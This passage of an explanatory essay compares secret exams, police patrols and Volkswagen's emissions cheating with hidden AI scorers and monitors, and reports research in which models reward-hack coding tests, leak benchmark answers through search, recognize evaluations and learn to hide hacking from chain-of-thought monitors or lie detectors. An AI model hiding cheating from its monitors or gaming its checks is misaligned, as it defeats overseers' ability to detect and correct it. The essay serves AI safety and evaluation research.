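Search added about 12 points on MedXpertQA, and the detected leaks can explain at most one of those points. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from legitimate research, which blocking search entirely would also prevent. On MedMCQA, leaked answers could account for much more of the gain.

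A narrower block leaves agents with more network access but is harder to get right. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next rejected a complete block because coding agents need the network to install software and read documentation. They blocked only commands for accessing the project's online repository, and told the agent why. After improving the block, they reviewed runs by hand and found that it had effectively eliminated the cheating, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Restricting an agent to approved sources can fail if the test itself came from one of them. Wang and colleagues tested a commercial agent whose sources were apparently curated. They found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions, but a 78% leakage rate on a benchmark built from PubMed, a medical research database that the agent searched.

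The easiest solution is often to change the test. Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code, because agents can then use the web and the project's history as they would in real work. The developer still has to keep the hidden tests out of the agents' reach, but has no public answer to block.

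## Secret audits, unannounced inspections and hidden monitors

Schools, police forces and regulators also have to decide how much to reveal about a measurement before it happens. A student who knows the exam questions can study only those, and a driver who knows where the police are can slow down only there. Secrecy prevents this, but it can make behavior worse, because a small chance of a small penalty may deter nobody.

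### Police patrols and exams

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked when schools should announce what a high-stakes exam will cover, and used the policing of speeding as a model. Suppose the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine everyone who speeds there. A driver gains 10 from each mile of speeding. The table shows the number of miles on which drivers obey the limit.

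| Fine | Secret patrols | Announced patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 |

With secret patrols, every mile has a 10% chance of a patrol. A fine of 50 then costs a speeding driver an average of 5 per mile, which is less than speeding is worth, so everyone speeds everywhere. A fine of 200 costs an average of 20 per mile, so nobody speeds. Announced patrols work with either fine, but only on the ten patrolled miles. In general, secret patrols deter speeding if

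patrolled share × fine > gain from speeding

which in this example requires a fine above 100.

Police who can't raise the fine above 50 can still do better than announcing every location. They can announce that all ten patrols are somewhere on a particular 49-mile stretch. Each mile of that stretch then has about a 20.4% chance of a patrol, and the average fine of 10.2 is just enough to deter speeding on all 49 miles. Concentrating patrols in time can have a similar effect. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime.

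The effort a student saves by skipping an exam topic corresponds to the gain from speeding. Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what they will test to students who find learning costly, since a small chance of a question on each topic won't get them to study every topic. Students who learn easily will study more if they don't know which topics will be tested.

Hidden tests for a coding agent resemble secret patrols. Suppose a specification has 100 requirements and the developer can test ten. If the developer rejects the whole program after a single failure, an agent that wants its work accepted has reason to meet all 100. If each failure loses the agent only a few points, the developer may get better results by announcing the ten requirements that matter most. But a penalty after a run has no effect on a model with fixed weights. Hidden tests can deter such a model from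 bad work only if training has taught it to expect them, or if it cares about passing for some other reason. They can still reveal bad work that they didn't deter.

### Rewards with secret weights

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who divides effort between two tasks and finds one of them easier. Only the worker knows which. The employer wants both tasks done and pays by a formula that takes a weighted sum of the results. They prove that if workers know the weights, no such formula can get them to put effort into both tasks whichever task is easier for them. Letting workers choose from several formulas doesn't solve the problem.

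They propose writing two formulas, each favoring a different task, and committing to choose between them at random. The worker knows both formulas but not which one will apply. Suppose one pays 3 for each hour on task A and 1 for each hour on task B, and the other reverses these rates. A worker who spends all ten hours on task A earns either 30 or 10, while one who spends five hours on each earns 20 under either formula. Both choices pay 20 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the time, provided that task A is only slightly easier.

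But a risk-averse worker has to be paid more to accept the added risk of an opaque scheme. Ederer and colleagues show that some transparent scheme always beats the opaque one if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. The opaque scheme is better in other settings, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very risk-averse and the results measure effort accurately.

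Ederer and colleagues trace the idea of unpredictable tests to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the test would cover. They also cite a proposal to assess English hospitals less predictably, after health service organizations had gamed a published list of indicators. When a magazine in the United States ranked law schools by a published formula, some schools cut their full-time enrollment to raise their students' median test score.

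The condition about risk makes the result hard to apply to AI systems. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, so a certain 20 is worth the same as an even chance of 30 or 10. A system trained on the two random formulas would behave like one trained on their published average, and would put all its effort into the easier task.

A pass mark can change this if balanced work can reach it. With a pass mark of 20 points, balanced work always passes and specialized work passes half the time, so maximizing the average now favors balance. With a pass mark of 25, specialized work still passes half the time, but balanced work never passes.

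### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Drivers can defeat secret patrols with a radar detector. In the example with a fine of 200, a driver whose detector always works can speed on 90 miles instead of none. Similarly, Volkswagen built software into its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

Regulators used to measure emissions mainly in a laboratory, where a car drove on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software recognized the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million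 cars worldwide had such software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from a different manufacturer, generally stayed within it. The researchers weren't trying to catch Volkswagen, but their tests revealed the high emissions because the software treated the tests as ordinary driving.

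Keeping the sequence of speeds secret would probably not have been enough. If a car's wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still, its software can detect that it is on rollers, whatever speeds the regulator chooses. An AI system can similarly recognize an evaluation if the files, prompts or tools look unlike real work, even if no questions have leaked. Withholding a test's contents prevents a system from memorizing the answers, but doesn't stop it from behaving differently whenever it recognizes a test.

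After the scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers it would add tests but did not say what they would be. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017. The rules for these tests are public, but traffic, weather and the exact route vary from one drive to the next. This variation makes the results less precise, and the road limit for nitrogen oxides was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to allow for measurement error.

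### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure as long as the key stays secret, even if the enemy captures the rest of the system. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing every cipher machine could take years. A public design also lets outsiders find its weaknesses and report them.

For a scorer, the principle suggests publishing the scoring rule and the method for generating test items, and keeping only the freshly drawn items secret. If some items leak, the developer draws new ones. The developer would have to build another scorer after a leak if the scorer's safety depended on nobody knowing how it works.

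The test design can be public when a generator can produce millions of inputs, because an agent that knows the generator but not which inputs will be drawn has little choice except to write a program that works on nearly all of them. A program that handles 90% of the possible inputs has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 randomly drawn tests. One that handles 99% still has a 61% chance, so the developer needs several hundred tests to catch rarer faults.

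The economic models already have this structure, because the drivers and the worker know the rules but not the outcome of the random choice.

Fresh test items don't help if the scoring rule is flawed, as with the language-model judges that accepted punctuation marks as correct answers. Hiding such a judge can delay exploitation by systems that don't already know the trick, which may be worth doing if nobody can yet fix the flaw. But the developer can't replace a judge's built-in weakness once it becomes known, as they could a test item, so finding and removing the flaw is a better use of effort than hiding it when removal is possible.

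### Hidden monitors

Developers also use measurements to catch AI systems doing something harmful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one frontier AI agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text that agent uses to plan them. Monitors are an important part of AI control, which is research into ways to use AI systems safely even if their intentions turn out to be bad.

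Developers may hide both scorers and monitors from the AI systems they measure, but for different purposes. Hiding a scorer limits how much the system can optimize for its score, so a high score still indicates good work. A hidden monitor is meant to catch or deter misconduct, and may find none for months.

A single mistake by a monitor can also do far more harm than one by a scorer. If a scorer wrongly passes 10 of 1,000 answers, the reported accuracy is one percentage point too high, but if a monitor misses 10 of 1,000 attempts to delete a company's data, the company may lose its data ten times. A developer can therefore accept an error rate in a scorer that would be unacceptable in a monitor.

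A monitor can deter an AI system only if the system knows it exists, just as secret patrols deter only drivers who expect them. In Ghosh's coding tests, a sentence about review or recording cut one model's cheating by about two-thirds. Announcing a hidden scorer works less reliably. Some agents stopped memorizing answers after learning of a held-out set, but others continued, and an agent that knows about hidden tests may look for them.

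Announcing a monitor also means the developer learns less about how the system behaves when it believes nobody is watching. The developer could announce that it monitors some runs but keep secret which ones. As in the speeding example, if reviewers examine 5% of runs, the penalty must be more than 20 times the system's gain to deter misconduct. A later penalty can't undo some kinds of damage, so random inspection suits ordinary work better than irreversible actions.

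A hidden monitor may not stay hidden, because each action it visibly blocks reveals something about what it looks for. This is a reason to limit how many answers it gives, as contest organizers do. Some models also reason about oversight unprompted, which OpenAI considers a prerequisite for circumventing monitoring. UK AISI reports that, in its pre-release tests, several of the properties that make models monitorable are getting weaker.

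### Training against a monitor

A monitor can lose its value if developers also use it to train the model. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of reward hacking. When they penalized the model for the signs the monitor found, it learned to hack without making this obvious in its reasoning.

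A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If honest solutions pass half the time and cheats pass 90% of the time, silent cheating earns more reward, so training will favor it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) relays Josh Levy's objection to this experiment. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, so the model only had to change what it wrote in its reasoning and could keep cheating openly in its actions. A monitor that read both might have made honest work the easier option. Baker and colleagues had withheld the actions from the monitor to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

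Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more recent example. It analyzes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning had come under the same pressure. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. As Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report, the results were:

| Measure | Change during training |
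|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted only the terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not observed, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so pressure on the reasoning is a more likely cause of the drop in mentions than training in general.

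A low monitor reading can therefore mean very different things. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) penalized a small model for settling on its final answer too early in its reasoning, which was a sign of cheating in their coding tasks. The median score for early settling ended at zero in all six training runs, but the share of programs that passed the visible test and failed a held-out one ranged from 9% to 94%. Only the held-out tests, which were not used in training, distinguished the good runs from the bad.

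Keeping the monitor out of training may not fully protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on toy tasks, found that when a model was penalized for admitting in its output that it had cheated, the admission also disappeared from its reasoning, which was not penalized. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a flawed reward can make hacking harder to detect. On average, the monitor in that study flagged only 18% of attempts that earned a high reward by hacking.

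Training against a monitor doesn't always teach concealment, though. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes experiments in which the research organization FAR used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. In one kind of reinforcement learning, a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, if training kept them close to an honest starting model, or if they learned from existing answers instead of their own. The post also describes a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, which found that rewarding features of the reasoning reduces monitorability when it conflicts with the reward for the output. Asking for readable reasoning doesn't create this conflict, but if the model can earn the output reward only by doing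 something the monitor penalizes, hiding it is an obvious solution.

### Validation instead of training

Developers can instead keep the monitor out of training and use it only to check finished models. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this is fundamentally different from training against the monitor, although it may look like a milder form of the same optimization because developers end up with a model that satisfies the monitor either way.

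Suppose developers have many ideas for training a model, and 10% of those ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. If developers train models one after another, discard those that fail and keep the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

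Now suppose the developers also penalize the model during training for failing the test. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights would get it past the test, training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

MacDermott compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, and the first passerby looks up the translation. The second test fails because people can look up the answer before they take it. An unannounced exam differs in a similar way from the emissions test whose procedure Volkswagen knew in advance.

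In the numerical example, only 18% of models pass, so the developers would train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. That is very expensive for a frontier model. Developers would probably return to an earlier stage of training and change something based on the failure. MacDermott acknowledges that validation usually guides the next attempt in this way, but considers it much closer to trying models at random than to training. This defense becomes weaker as the changes follow the test's results more closely.

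A commenter raised the further problem that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep going until some model passes will get an aligned one only about 35% of the time, because if none of the ideas work, they will eventually accept a misaligned model. A long run of failures should therefore lower their confidence in the model that finally passes.

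The quality of the test also matters. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests can give stronger evidence if their errors are independent. With two tests as good as the one in the main example, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, although only 9% of models would pass both. A second test would add much less if it shared the first one's weaknesses.

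Withholding every detector from training would also have a drawback, since developers need some way to reward good behavior. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise recommends training on some monitors and keeping others for evaluation, with the two groups sharing as few errors as possible. Developers who train against a fixed detector of a model's internal activity could, for instance, build a new detector afterwards to check the result.

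When a reserved detector finds a problem, penalizing the model until the alarm stops would turn the detector into a training signal. The post lists other responses, such as repairing the training task that made the cheating possible. This removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model what triggers the detector, so the developers can reuse the detector on the retrained model.
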